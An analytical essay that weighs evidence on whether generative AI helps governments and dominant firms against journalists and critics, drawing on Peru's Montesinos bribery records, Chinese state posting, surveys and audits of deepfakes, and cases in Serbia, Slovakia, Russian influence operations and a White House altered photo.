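# Does generative AI shift power toward incumbents and away from critics and journalists?

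## What would count as a shift of power toward incumbents?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. They include language models that act as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. One worry is that these systems help people who hold power against people who try to expose or restrain them. The opposite is also plausible, since a journalist can use the same tools as a ministry. Deciding between the two requires defining terms and choosing a standard of comparison.

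An incumbent is a government, ruling party, security service or dominant company that holds power and wants to keep it. A critic is a journalist, dissident, activist or opposition figure who tries to expose or constrain an incumbent. The labels describe positions and don't imply that an actor is right or wrong. Critics sometimes lie, and an opposition party that wins an election becomes an incumbent.

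Critics seldom command police or large budgets, but they can find evidence of wrongdoing, get it believed, and help people act on it together. Peru in the 1990s is an unusually well documented case because the secret-police chief Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the country in President Alberto Fujimori's name, kept receipts for his bribes and filmed himself paying them. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido 2004) uses those records to compare what he paid to neutralise each check on the government. A majority in Congress cost him less than $300,000 a month, and the judges cost perhaps $250,000 (a guess, because the data on judges are incomplete). The television channels cost more than $3 million a month.

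Television owners were richer than judges, which may explain part of the gap, but McMillan and Zoido think two other reasons matter more. Montesinos needed only some of the politicians and judges, so none of them could demand much, whereas a single popular channel outside his control could do him serious harm. Television also helps citizens coordinate. Protesting alone achieves little, so each person wants to know that others have heard of an abuse and will probably react too, and a broadcast gives them that common knowledge.

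The regime's fall supports this. In September 2000 the congressman Fernando Olivera obtained a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to change sides. Channel N, a cable outlet with an audience in the tens of thousands that Montesinos had not bribed, showed the tape repeatedly. The bigger channels then defied Montesinos and showed it too, and the government collapsed.

### Three suspected mechanisms

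Fabricated evidence made with generative AI could interfere with this process. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. An incumbent could use one to disgrace a reporter, or could feed a forged document to a newsroom and expose the forgery after publication. An activist could also use the same software to fake a tape of a minister taking money.

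Harassment is another possible way for generative AI to shift power toward incumbents. A harassment campaign is repeated, coordinated abuse or smears meant to exhaust, discredit or silence a target. Montesinos had to pay for his publicity piece by piece. McMillan and Zoido report that the tabloid *El Tío* received $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article, and that the tabloids ran hundreds of stories defaming journalists who investigated the government. One headline called three of them "the rabid animals of the anti-Peruvian press". The fear is that language models that write and post by themselves remove most of that cost and can tailor the abuse to each victim.

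The remaining mechanism is denial, which does not require anyone to make a fake. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Scholars call the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. Kouri did not dispute the tape, but said that the $15,000 was a personal loan. McMillan and Zoido suggest that this story was so implausible that it may have spread the news further. A politician in the same position today could say that AI generated the video.

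### A comparative test

Each of these mechanisms can hurt critics without shifting power toward incumbents. Power shifts toward incumbents only if they gain more than critics do, compared with a world without generative AI. A reporter who loses a month to a deepfake scandal but uses a language model to find a minister's hidden company in a leaked archive may be better off overall. If the police would have jailed the reporter anyway, even a vicious deepfake released on the day of the arrest changes little.

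Three questions make the comparison easier to apply.

- **Who can use the tool more cheaply?** The relevant figure is the saving measured against what each side could already afford. A ministry that has always employed propagandists saves some wages, while a village activist who never had a video editor gains a new ability.
- **Whose output reaches people and is acted on?** A thousand fluent articles that nobody reads have no political effect. One forged confession may have a large effect if a prosecutor accepts it.
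- **Who loses more when everything is doubted?** Critics depend on belief, because evidence is most of what they have. A security service can arrest people whether or not anyone believes its press releases. Some rulers, though, also depend on being believed.

The answers can conflict for the same tool. Critics might gain more than incumbents from lower costs and still lose overall because their material does not spread.

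### Why a tool open to everyone can still favour one side

Economists of innovation have studied how a technology available to everyone can enrich only some. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece asked why firms that invent things so often lose the profits to others. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. It lost the market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Royal Crown, a small drinks company, was the first to sell a diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi copied it almost at once. Teece argued that when a technology is easy to imitate, success depends on complementary assets, meaning the factories, distribution networks, marketing and after-sales service that a firm needs to turn the technology into sales.

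In politics, the complementary assets are police, courts, broadcasters, money and impunity, and incumbents usually have more of them. *Why Democracy Needs a Level Playing Field* (Way and Levitsky, 2010) argues that in many regimes, unequal access to resources, media and state institutions undermines competition more than fraud or repression does. An opposition that cannot raise money or get on television may gradually weaken between elections even if the government arrests no one.

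McMillan and Zoido give the idea a simple formal shape. They write the value of control to Montesinos as V(M, J), where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J records the same for the judiciary. The two are complementary when

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) + V(0, 1),

that is, when holding both is worth more than the sum of holding each alone. In Peru, they argue, V(0, 1) was zero, because control of the courts could not save him if he lost the media. The same inequality describes the suspicion about generative AI if the ability to fabricate takes the place of one of the two assets. A fake recording has some value to anybody, and much more to someone who also controls a national broadcaster and the prosecutor's office.

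Peru's government used such assets against Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of the country's second-largest television channel. In 1997 the channel began to air investigations of Montesinos and the intelligence service. The Interior Ministry stripped Ivcher of his citizenship, which the law required of a channel owner, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders who answered to Montesinos. No critic could have done anything comparable in return. But the takeover led to street demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives, so even a ruthless government could not use these powers freely.

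The opposing argument starts from the same inequality. Incumbents already had writers, investigators and film crews, so a tool that makes such work nearly free should matter most to people who had none. Research on the internet supports a version of this. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) point out that low barriers to entry on social media weaken gatekeepers and give the opposition and whistleblowers an outlet. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied how VK, a Russian social network, affected the protests of 2011, using an instrumental-variable design that relies on differences in the network's spread that should be unrelated to local politics. VoxEU's summary of the work, *Social media and protest participation*, reports that a 10% increase in VK penetration raised the chance of a protest by 4 percentage points and the size of the crowd by 19%. There was no relation below a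 certain level of penetration.

Mobile internet also seems to have hurt incumbents in elections. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2022) finds that the expansion of mobile internet in Europe reduced incumbent parties' vote shares. Populist, anti-establishment parties gained votes as a result, but other opposition parties did not.

These findings may apply only partly to generative AI. Social networks gave critics an audience, the complementary asset they most lacked. Generative AI reduces the labour of producing and analysing material, but an activist with a phone could already produce material. The precedent holds best for critics whose main obstacle was labour, such as a small newsroom with a leak too large to read. Governments also adapted to the internet. *Political Effects of the Internet and Social Media*, by Zhuravskaya, Petrova and Enikolopov,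 reviews the effects on voting and protest, and how autocracies came to use social media for surveillance and propaganda.

### The baseline before generative AI

By the late 2010s some governments could already manage a large online public without silencing all of it. The political scientist Margaret Roberts sorts the Chinese methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening or punishing people for what they say. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, reports that the authorities aimed it mostly at prominent people such as journalists, activists and users with large followings. Ordinary users faced friction instead. The state blocked foreign websites, filtered keywords and had posts removed, so finding information took extra time or money. Flooding means drowning unwelcome information in distracting or misleading content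 instead of deleting it.

Roberts describes friction and flooding as a tax on information. A determined reader can get past them, but most people do not bother. Surveys of urban residents in China found only about 3 to 5% using a virtual private network (VPN), the standard way around the national firewall, and only half of internet users in one survey knew that the firewall existed. That ignorance protects the government, because people who notice censorship tend to become angry and curious. Friction and flooding work least well in a crisis, when people want information enough to make the effort. When the authorities suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, people in mainland China downloaded what Roberts and a co-author believe were millions of VPNs, and use of other blocked sites rose.

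The best measurement of flooding comes from the emails of the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi Province, which an anonymous blogger leaked in 2014. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 posts that workers had written on official instruction while posing as ordinary citizens. Nearly all the posts came from more than 200 government agencies. The workers were mostly government employees who apparently received no extra pay, and a search for automated accounts found none.

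The researchers then extrapolated from the archive, which held 30,215 posts from a single year. They knew of 202 accounts in the archive that existed almost solely for this work, and they identified 829 more in the district. They multiplied the number of archived posts by 1,031/202 and got about 154,000 posts a year for Zhanggong, or 0.531 per internet user. Applying that rate to Jiangxi gave 10.65 million posts, and applying the provincial rate to all of China gave 448 million.

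That total is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. The extrapolation from Zhanggong to Jiangxi province implies about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi, but the extrapolation from Jiangxi to the whole country divides by 14.68 million. Using Zhanggong's rate of posts per internet user throughout would give roughly 328 million. King and colleagues also state that one in 178 posts on commercial sites was fabricated, but their own figures, 212 million such posts among some 80 billion, give about one in 380. The order of magnitude holds after either correction, provided that Zhanggong is typical. A survey by private message offers some support for that assumption, in which 59% of suspected government posters elsewhere admitted to such work, compared with 57% of known ones and 19% of a comparison group.

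Surprisingly, about 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading about patriotism, revolutionary martyrs and similar themes, and almost none argued with critics. They came in bursts, several of them around events that might lead to protests. Within hours of an official email about riots in Xinjiang in 2013, the district reported hundreds of posts about the "China Dream" and local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim was distraction, though they could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone. Generative AI could now write such posts, but the state already had the staff to do it, so automating the work would not by itself give the state a power it lacked.

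*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) offers a broader theory of why rulers invest in information. Of the dictators who took office in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62% presided over more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who started in the 2000s. Guriev and Treisman think that many newer autocrats survive by persuading citizens that they are competent. In their model, a small informed elite can observe the ruler's competence directly but the public cannot, and the public revolts if it concludes that the ruler is incompetent. The ruler can censor the elite's messages, buy its silence or broadcast propaganda. Censorship and bribes use up money that would otherwise support living standards. The method works only while the public fails to notice it. Consistent with this, Gallup polls show that highly educated people in heavily censored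 countries are up to 8 percentage points less likely than others to call their media free.

In an earlier model, presented in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman found that censorship and co-optation can substitute for each other, and that each makes propaganda more effective. By that logic, if generative AI makes propaganda cheaper, the rulers who gain most are those who can also censor or buy off the people able to contradict it.

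The two accounts of the baseline differ on why people don't rebel. King and colleagues assume that Chinese citizens know their grievances and that the government works to stop them from acting together. Guriev and Treisman argue that some autocrats are popular and that many of their citizens have no wish to resist. This difference matters most for the question about doubt. A government that only needs to distract people can tolerate an internet that nobody trusts, but general distrust is a greater risk to a ruler who depends on a reputation for competence, because it could spread to his own broadcasts. He would gain only if the public came to doubt his critics more than it doubted him.

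## Who is attacked with AI-generated content, and by whom?

Almost anyone can use generative AI, so one way to find out whom it favours is to look at who has used it so far, and against whom. Several organisations have counted attacks on journalists, activists and politicians. Most could count only the cases that reached them, so their totals don't show how often journalists or activists in general are attacked.

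### Fraudsters and foreign propagandists

The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders identified at least 100 journalists in 27 countries who were impersonated in deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025. Its guide for journalists, *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)*, describes these cases as only the visible part of a much larger phenomenon. It sorts deepfakes of journalists into scams, manipulation of opinion and harassment.

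Scams are the most common type of attack. A fraudster uses a presenter's face to sell a food supplement or an investment, or fakes the presenter's arrest to get people to click on a link, and often pays a platform to promote the result. One journalist may face hundreds of these fakes at once, and usually learns of them from relatives or from angry strangers who have lost money. Other fakes try to manipulate opinion by showing a journalist making a false claim, either to make the claim credible or to discredit the journalist. Still others are made to harass journalists, not to fool anyone. These have shown reporters as pigs or jihadists, and women reporters in invented sexual scenes.

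Women made up 74 of the 100, according to Reporters Without Borders' *RSF News* (2026). The guide gives no figures for the three types and names no attackers, but it says television and online journalists are frequent targets because the public knows their faces. A fraudster has no reason to prefer an investigative reporter to a sports presenter, so many of the 100 may not be critics of anyone powerful. This is consistent with an analysis from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, which found that people often make deepfakes for "impersonation for profit", according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*.

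Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists’ safety and press freedom* identifies 58 incidents between 2022 and 2026 in which someone used AI to obstruct or intimidate a journalist. The Dutch organisation found them in Mapping Media Freedom, a European database to which journalists report attacks.

| Category | Incidents | Share of the 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 17 | 29% |
| Russian disinformation | 16 | 28% |
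| Sexual deepfakes | 5 | 9% |
| Political intimidation | 5 | 9% |
| Not described | 15 | 26% |

The four named categories add up to 43 incidents, and Free Press Unlimited does not say what the other 15 were. Even if all 15 were political attacks, there would be only 20 political attacks, about a third of the total. Some of those could have come from private individuals or opposition parties.

The Russian cases involve a foreign incumbent. The campaigns imitate Western newsreaders, and sometimes whole news sites, to spread stories that favour Russia or damage Ukraine. Their organisers want to use the newsreaders' credibility and have no particular quarrel with them. The government harmed is usually Ukraine's or that of the country where the newsreader works.

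Attacks on European journalists in general have a different set of perpetrators. Media Freedom Rapid Response's *Six Years Monitoring Media Freedom Violations in Europe* (2026) analyses 6,092 violations in the consortium's database, recorded from 2020 to 2025 in the 27 EU member states and nine candidate countries. Political actors, police and courts were responsible for 40% of them, and private individuals for 29%. "Spoofing", which covers fake websites, doctored photographs and deepfakes, has grown quickly but accounts for 109 cases, less than 2% of the total. There were 414 cases of arrest, detention or imprisonment.

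So European officials often attack journalists, but mostly without AI-generated content. More than half of the cases involving political actors were verbal. A politician can smear a reporter in his own name at a press conference, without needing a fake. Part of the contrast may arise because monitors can easily classify a police officer who detains a photographer, but may never learn who made a video.

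The database also has limits as a measure of change. Media Freedom Rapid Response's *Monitoring Report* states that the raw number of alerts does not indicate how severe a country's situation is and should not be used alone to compare countries. Recorded spoofing could also have grown partly because journalists have learned to recognise and report it.

### What women in public life report

A survey can reach people who never reported an attack. Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025) ran one for UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, between August and November 2025. *Tipping point* analyses responses from about 640 women in 119 countries, mainly journalists, activists and human rights defenders. Of these women, 70% had experienced online violence in the course of their work.

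The researchers used purposive sampling, approaching the kinds of people they wanted to hear from instead of drawing names at random. UN Women, UNESCO, the International Center for Journalists and their partners sent the questionnaire through networks they trusted, and recipients passed it on. This kept out fake responses, but the researchers say that nobody can generalise the percentages to all women in these professions. Women who have suffered abuse may be more willing to answer a survey about it, and those driven out of public life by abuse may never have received the questionnaire.

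Of the 558 women who answered the question about AI, which began "To the best of your knowledge", 23.8% said that some of the online violence against them had involved AI. The share was 19% among journalists and media workers, 28% among human rights defenders and activists, and 30% among writers and other public communicators, such as content creators. These groups overlap because respondents could choose more than one profession. The 558 must include at least 110 women who had not reported online violence in their work, so the share among women who had could be as high as 30%.

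Respondents may overreport or underreport AI-assisted abuse. A woman will recognise a fake video of herself, but she cannot know whether a person or a language model wrote the threats in her inbox. UN News (2026) reports from a second brief on the same survey that 6% had been victims of deepfakes. If that figure is comparable with the 23.8%, most of what respondents called AI-assisted abuse took some other form, and they had to guess whether AI was involved. The researchers have left their analysis of perpetrators to a later edition, so we cannot yet use the 23.8% to assess the role of governments.

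In the survey, 42% of women journalists and media workers said they had experienced offline abuse, harassment or attacks connected with online violence, up from 20% in a similar survey in 2020. The share who had experienced any online violence hardly changed over the same five years, rising from 73% to 75%. These results do not establish that AI caused the increase in offline harm, even though ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The December 2025 brief does not compare women who reported AI-assisted abuse with those who did not, and the two surveys reached different women. Posetti and colleagues found the increase statistically significant, but a significance test does not correct for differences in who chose to answer.

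### Politicians as victims

The defined group with the best coverage is members of national parliaments in the European Union. For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched in July 2026 for the names of 5,872 sitting members on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or voyeuristic photographs. He used a Google search tool and sorted the results without downloading any images. As a check, he also searched for 100 invented names, and the only hits were seven that happened to match real adult performers.

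Shultz found 138 women and nine men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That is about one in 14 women and one in 500 men. After he adjusted for age, prominence, political orientation and other factors, the odds for women were 33 times those for men.

"Associated with" is a broad term here. Some members appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a politician's biography and ordinary photographs beside a link to a nudifier, an app that turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. Others, including eight of the nine men, appeared only in leftover search results. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, repeated the exercise in September for all 720 members of the European Parliament, using 200 websites. They found 46 women, one in six of the female members, and four men. Manipulated sexual images were live for eight members, all women, while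 22 members appeared on gateway pages and 37 had search results whose content had disappeared or perhaps never existed. The headline numbers therefore measure contact with this industry more than finished fakes.

Among women in national parliaments, ministers and party leaders were more exposed than their junior colleagues. The affected members of the European Parliament came from the Left, the Greens, the large centrist groups and the far right. This spread looks more like the work of businesses that target famous people than a campaign against any one government's opponents. But Shultz did not record whether members belonged to the government or the opposition, so his audit cannot show which group is affected more.

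The result for seniority is less secure than the result for gender. Shultz's earlier preliminary study, published under the same title as the audit, covered about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies and some two dozen websites. Both studies found a gap between women and men, but they differed on seniority and legal bans. In the smaller study, seniority predicted little, and legislators in countries that explicitly ban deepfake pornography appeared less often. In the larger audit, senior women were more exposed and the bans made no visible difference.

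Officeholders who are victims of sexualized deepfakes keep the other advantages of office. Rochel (2026) reports in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes*, a German news report on the national audit, that 119 members of the European Parliament are pressing for stricter measures. A freelance reporter who appears on the same websites has no comparable way to change the rules.

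### Why attackers are hard to identify

None of these counts includes a figure for attacks by the target's own government. Such attacks may be rare, or investigators may seldom be able to prove them.

Identifying who is responsible for an attack means finding out who made the file, who spread it, and who ordered or paid for it. Generative AI mainly makes it harder to find out who made the file. A convincing fake video used to require skill, equipment and often several people, any of whom might talk. Now one person can make one alone, and if the model runs on a private computer, no company has a log of the request.

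The people who run the websites are hard to reach too. Shultz and colleagues note that many are anonymous or live outside the EU, where regulators can rarely enforce the duty to appoint a European representative. EU law also requires advertisers to state who paid for an advertisement, but Shultz describes thousands of Facebook advertisements for nudifiers that gave invented or unverifiable details. Advertisements aimed at Singapore and Taiwan gave details that looked genuine, and most of those pointed to Southeast Asia.

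Propaganda networks hide their sources by reposting material until readers cannot tell where a story began. Portal Kombat, one of the Russian campaigns in Free Press Unlimited's count, consists of at least 193 websites that contain no original writing, only material reposted from pro-Russian accounts and news channels. Investigators still linked the sites to Russia, helped by the size of the operation, its repeated use of the same sites, and Viginum, a French agency that looks for foreign interference.

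A single video aimed at a provincial reporter is harder to attribute because it leaves no pattern to trace, and the officials who might investigate it may answer to the suspect. Large foreign campaigns are thus easier to attribute than small domestic ones, so the 16 Russian cases may seem more prominent among the 58 than they would if every attacker were known.

It is also not safe to infer who made a fake from who benefits from it, because an incumbent can exploit a fake that a stranger made for their own reasons. Free Press Unlimited reports that nationalist parties used a manipulated video of the Serbian journalist Dinko Gruhonjić to accuse him of treason, but that it was unclear who had made the video.

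Internal records exposed both Zhanggong's fabricated posts and Montesinos's bribes, and both operations needed many people. If language models do the writing, fewer people will know about an operation and be able to leak it.

### Undercounting in closed countries

Even in open countries, the counts miss many cases. Free Press Unlimited counted only five sexual cases across Europe over about four years, yet it found websites with explicit deepfakes of thirteen Dutch women, three of them journalists, "with relatively little effort". Few victims go to the authorities. According to UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026), only 22% of the women journalists surveyed had reported incidents to the police, twice the earlier share. Nearly half said that they censor themselves on social media, which gives attackers less reason to target them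 again.

Each of these obstacles is probably worse in a closed country. A journalist there who goes to the police may be complaining to the people who attacked her, and local groups that record the case can lose their licence or have members jailed. The counts also cover closed countries less well. Mapping Media Freedom covers neither Russia nor Belarus. Posetti and colleagues offered their questionnaire in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish, but not in Chinese, Russian or Persian. The audits covered only parliaments in the EU.

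Another possible reason for the lack of recorded cases is that the harshest governments have little use for deepfakes, because they can jail their critics. By February 2026, Azerbaijan had held the journalist Sevinj Vagifgizi for more than 800 days, which Reporters Without Borders attributes to her investigations of corruption in the regime. Low numbers from such countries fit both explanations, and the present data are not enough to distinguish between them.

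Governments that hold elections and tolerate some independent media have more reason to discredit a reporter than to jail her, because open repression damages the image they rely on. The European database covers countries with heavy official pressure on the press, including Serbia, Georgia and Türkiye. If officials there had been using AI fakes against journalists on a large scale, more than 58 incidents would probably have surfaced across the continent, even if most of the culprits remained unknown. The low count is modest evidence that they were not yet doing so by early 2026, at least with fakes that journalists could recognise. This evidence does not cover AI-written abuse, which victims may be unable to distinguish from abuse written by a person.

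## Does cheap fabrication hurt critics more than the powerful?

The number of attacks does not show how much harm each one does. A hundred fakes may go unnoticed while one drives a reporter out of the country for a summer. The harm depends on how someone picks a target, makes the fake, releases it and gets other people to spread it, and on how police, prosecutors, employers and platforms then respond. Generative AI makes the fake cheaper to produce, but it does not supply the other resources that the later steps require.

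Incumbents are more attractive targets for forgers because they are famous, there is plenty of footage of them, and a fake president interests more people than a fake reporter. But many of these fakes do them little harm. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* reports that most of the deepfakes in Purdue University's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database were not meant to mislead anyone. Some were absurd satire, and many flattered the candidate they showed. Famous victims can also reply quickly, because reporters will ask for a statement and print it. Critics probably attract fewer political fakes, but they have fewer ways to respond, especially when officials are among those spreading the fake.

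### When officials amplify a fake

Dinko Gruhonjić teaches journalism at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia and has reported for nearly thirty years on Serbia's responsibility for war crimes in the 1990s. At a festival in Dubrovnik in 2023, he joked about nationalists who had searched his family tree and decided that his real name was Sabahudin, which suggests Muslim ancestry. He said they had done this even though he had "a fine name, Dinko, like Dinko Šakić". Šakić commanded Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the Croatian fascists of the Second World War.

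In March 2024 a clip of the remark spread on Serbian social media. *Serbian Professor Faces Nationalist Backlash Over Misinterpreted Remarks* (Kosanović, 2024) compared it with the full recording. Someone had cut the talk off after the remark and added pictures explaining who Šakić was. Online outlets then falsely reported that Gruhonjić had said he was proud to share the name. Several also reported that he made the remark at that year's festival, where he had not spoken.

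The video of Gruhonjić's talk was probably made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. Gruhonjić (2026) writes in *Targeting Journalists in Serbia* that someone had edited his talk, and Kosanović describes only cuts and added photographs. However, Gruhonjić also calls the video a deepfake in the same passage, and Free Press Unlimited lists it as AI-manipulated. If the video was only edited in the ordinary way, one of the five European cases that Free Press Unlimited classes as AI-facilitated political intimidation did not require AI.

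Kosanović's fact-check appeared in Serbian on 20 March and did not stop the campaign. Milenko Jovanov, a senior official of the ruling party, called Gruhonjić an Ustaša in parliament. Aleksandar Vulin, a former head of Serbia's security and intelligence agency, said that if he were still in charge, Gruhonjić would have to explain himself to the authorities at length. On 21 March Gruhonjić's seventeen-year-old daughter left for school and found graffiti on their building with the message that Šakić was waiting to welcome her father to his "eternal home". A week later several dozen people blockaded his faculty for four days and demanded his dismissal. Death threats came by phone and online.

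Gruhonjić asked the police to assess the danger, and after nearly two months they told his lawyer that he was safe. By then the European Federation of Journalists had arranged private security and he was carrying a panic button, which he kept for four months. He spent two months of that summer abroad. Press freedom groups counted fifteen attacks on him in a joint statement that the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe published a year after the clip. None of the threats he had reported to the special prosecutor had led to a prosecution, and he faced two criminal complaints for hate speech.

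Much of this comes from Gruhonjić's own account, which he presents as one person's perspective, though the joint statement supports him on the threats, the official involvement and the lack of prosecutions. His troubles also predate the clip, as vandals had covered the front of his building with nationalist slogans in 2020. About two months before the clip spread, he told a similar story about his name on the television channel N1. It drew no reaction then, but the anecdote became dangerous when tabloids and politicians took it up.

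Such a route to a mass audience seems well established in Serbia. According to the fact-checking network SEE Check, a pro-government X account called Detektor laži ("Lie Detector") posted one clip two hours before the news programme *Dnevnik* broadcast it, and tabloids often base articles on the account's videos. The account has only about 14,000 followers, so its influence depends on the media that pick up its material.

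The campaign did not silence Gruhonjić, who still teaches and writes, though he expects to lose his post eventually. More than 80 students signed a letter supporting him, and about a hundred friends and colleagues came to paint over the graffiti.

### When officials help the victim

Monika Tódová investigates corruption for the Slovak newspaper *Denník N*, including around Robert Fico, a former prime minister who was trying to return to office in September 2023. Two days before that month's election, a clip appeared in which she and Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes in Roma settlements. It consisted of two still photographs and just over two minutes of AI-generated conversation. The International Press Institute's *Fake Voices of Europe* calls it the first known AI-generated audio deepfake of a journalist in the EU.

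| Time, 28 September 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the clip, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posts it on Telegram |
| 15:05 | Peter Marček posts it on Facebook, where it finds its largest audience |
| about 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová the link |
| 15:58 | *Denník N* announces that the clip is a hoax |
| 16:41 | The national police warn of manipulated election recordings |
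| 21:51 | The news agency AFP, a fact-checker for Facebook's owner, publishes an analysis |

A 48-hour ban on election coverage had begun that morning, which limited what the media could say about the clip. The newspaper still responded within 40 minutes of when Tódová saw it, and the police within an hour and a half. The head of an interior ministry centre that deals with foreign interference urged the platforms to delete or label it. Facebook labelled it but left it up.

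Fico's party won with almost 23% of the vote, against just under 18% for Progressive Slovakia. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a sceptical analysis of the case, puts more weight on low trust in Slovakia and on politicians who spread false material. It is also unclear who made the clip. The International Press Institute attributes it to pro-Russian actors, but could trace it only to a deleted Telegram channel that may have belonged to Harabin's wife.

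Tódová said the fake was so stupid that she just laughed. She had a newspaper behind her, the police took her side that day, and the other victim was famous and had his own party headquarters. But in January 2024, after Fico had returned to office, prosecutors refused to open an investigation because they saw no crime. They may have had ordinary legal reasons.

The AI-made conversation seems to have hurt its target much less than the crude edit hurt Gruhonjić. Officials' behaviour is a likely reason, though two cases can't establish it. The Slovak clip was also tied to an election and lost most of its use when the polls closed.

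### Stolen names and invented newspapers

Russian campaigns that impersonate journalists to appear credible can harm those journalists. One such campaign, Storm-1516, which came to light in August 2023, publishes false stories on imitation news sites, often using a real journalist's name or face. *‘I found out I’d been impersonated months later’*, an article by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, describes several victims.

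Robert Schmidt, a German freelance reporter living in France, learned that he had been impersonated when an editor in eastern Europe wrote to him in March 2025 to ask about his investigation of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. He had never investigated her. Months earlier, someone had used his name on a story claiming that her foundation supplied children to paedophiles, and had opened a YouTube channel in his name with a single video, a supposed interview with a former employee. A source for a story about Belarus later hesitated to work with Schmidt because of the impersonation, and he does not know how many other people stayed away without telling him.

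In March 2026 the operation used the name of Jorge Liboreiro, who covers EU politics for Euronews. The false story said that Péter Magyar, the main challenger to the Hungarian prime minister Viktor Orbán, had attacked Donald Trump and promised to undo agreements with the United States. Liboreiro thought the style was very close to his own. The foreign operation was using a journalist's name to help the incumbent against his challenger a month before the election.

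Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies the operation, says its organisers do not usually choose extremely well-known journalists. They may want a credible byline whose owner won't notice for a while. Fame is therefore less of a handicap for incumbents than it first seems, because forgers sometimes prefer people few readers would recognise.

Much of Storm-1516's work can be done without AI. For the fake newspaper *The London Telegraph*, the organisers took a photograph of Helen Brown, an arts writer at the real *Telegraph*, from her social media profile and put it beside the name "Charlotte Davies". In the operation's first story, about a villa in Egypt that President Zelensky had supposedly bought, an actor played a journalist. More than a year later, the organisers staged that journalist's murder for another story.

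AI writes the ordinary articles that make such a site look like a newspaper. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida law officer who moved to Russia, used commercial AI tools to fill a network of more than 160 sites with tens of thousands of articles, many of them based on real news. The EU sanctioned him in December 2025 for running the network from Moscow and supporting Storm-1516.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare measurement of what AI changed, comparing what DC Weekly, one of the operation's sites, published before and after its operators adopted AI. The paper found that the site produced more disinformation after adopting AI and that the breadth of its content shifted. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* puts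 the sample at nearly 23,000 articles and reports that output doubled.

This is good evidence that AI lets a propagandist publish more without an obvious loss of quality, but weaker evidence of political effect. A comparison of one site over time cannot rule out that its operators also gained more money or staff. Survey participants read an article because researchers showed it to them, but if few people visit a site, doubling the number of articles on it may have no effect.

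NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) covers a study by the analytics company Graphika of nine influence operations, all of which had adopted generative AI but often used it badly. The lower cost may matter more for newcomers. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at the company Alethea says that generative AI has reduced the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence campaigns. A ruling party or company that could not have built an operation like Storm-1516 itself might be able to hire one.

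Businesses now make similar sites for profit. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* describes an investigation by the news site Futurism into a company that had bought dozens of legitimate publications and published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names. After Futurism asked about the names, the company deleted dozens of profiles and admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people", but it kept publishing faster than any human staff could. Although the company was not trying to help any government, the more such sites there are, the harder it becomes for a small investigative outlet to show a stranger that it is real. A ministry has less of this problem because it can publish under an official address that people recognise.

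### A government that does not hide

A forger who fears the consequences benefits from secrecy, but in January 2026 the White House published an altered photograph of an arrested activist from its own account. On 18 January protesters had interrupted a service at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where a pastor is also an official of the immigration agency ICE. Four days later federal agents arrested the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong for her part in the protest. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a picture of her being led away with a calm expression. About half an hour later the White House posted the same picture, altered to show Levy Armstrong weeping, with a caption calling her a "far-left agitator".

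The photograph was certainly altered, because Noem's version was already public. AI was probably used, but that is less certain. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that Google's tool for finding hidden marks in AI-made images at first indicated that Google's AI had changed the picture, but a later test indicated the opposite. The White House did not deny the alteration and referred reporters to a post in which its spokesman Kaelan Dorr wrote, "The memes will continue."

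Fortune (2026) describes the picture as one of many AI images from the administration, many of them cartoonish. This one was realistic and unlabelled, so many viewers must have taken it for a genuine picture of the arrest. It was defended as a meme afterwards.

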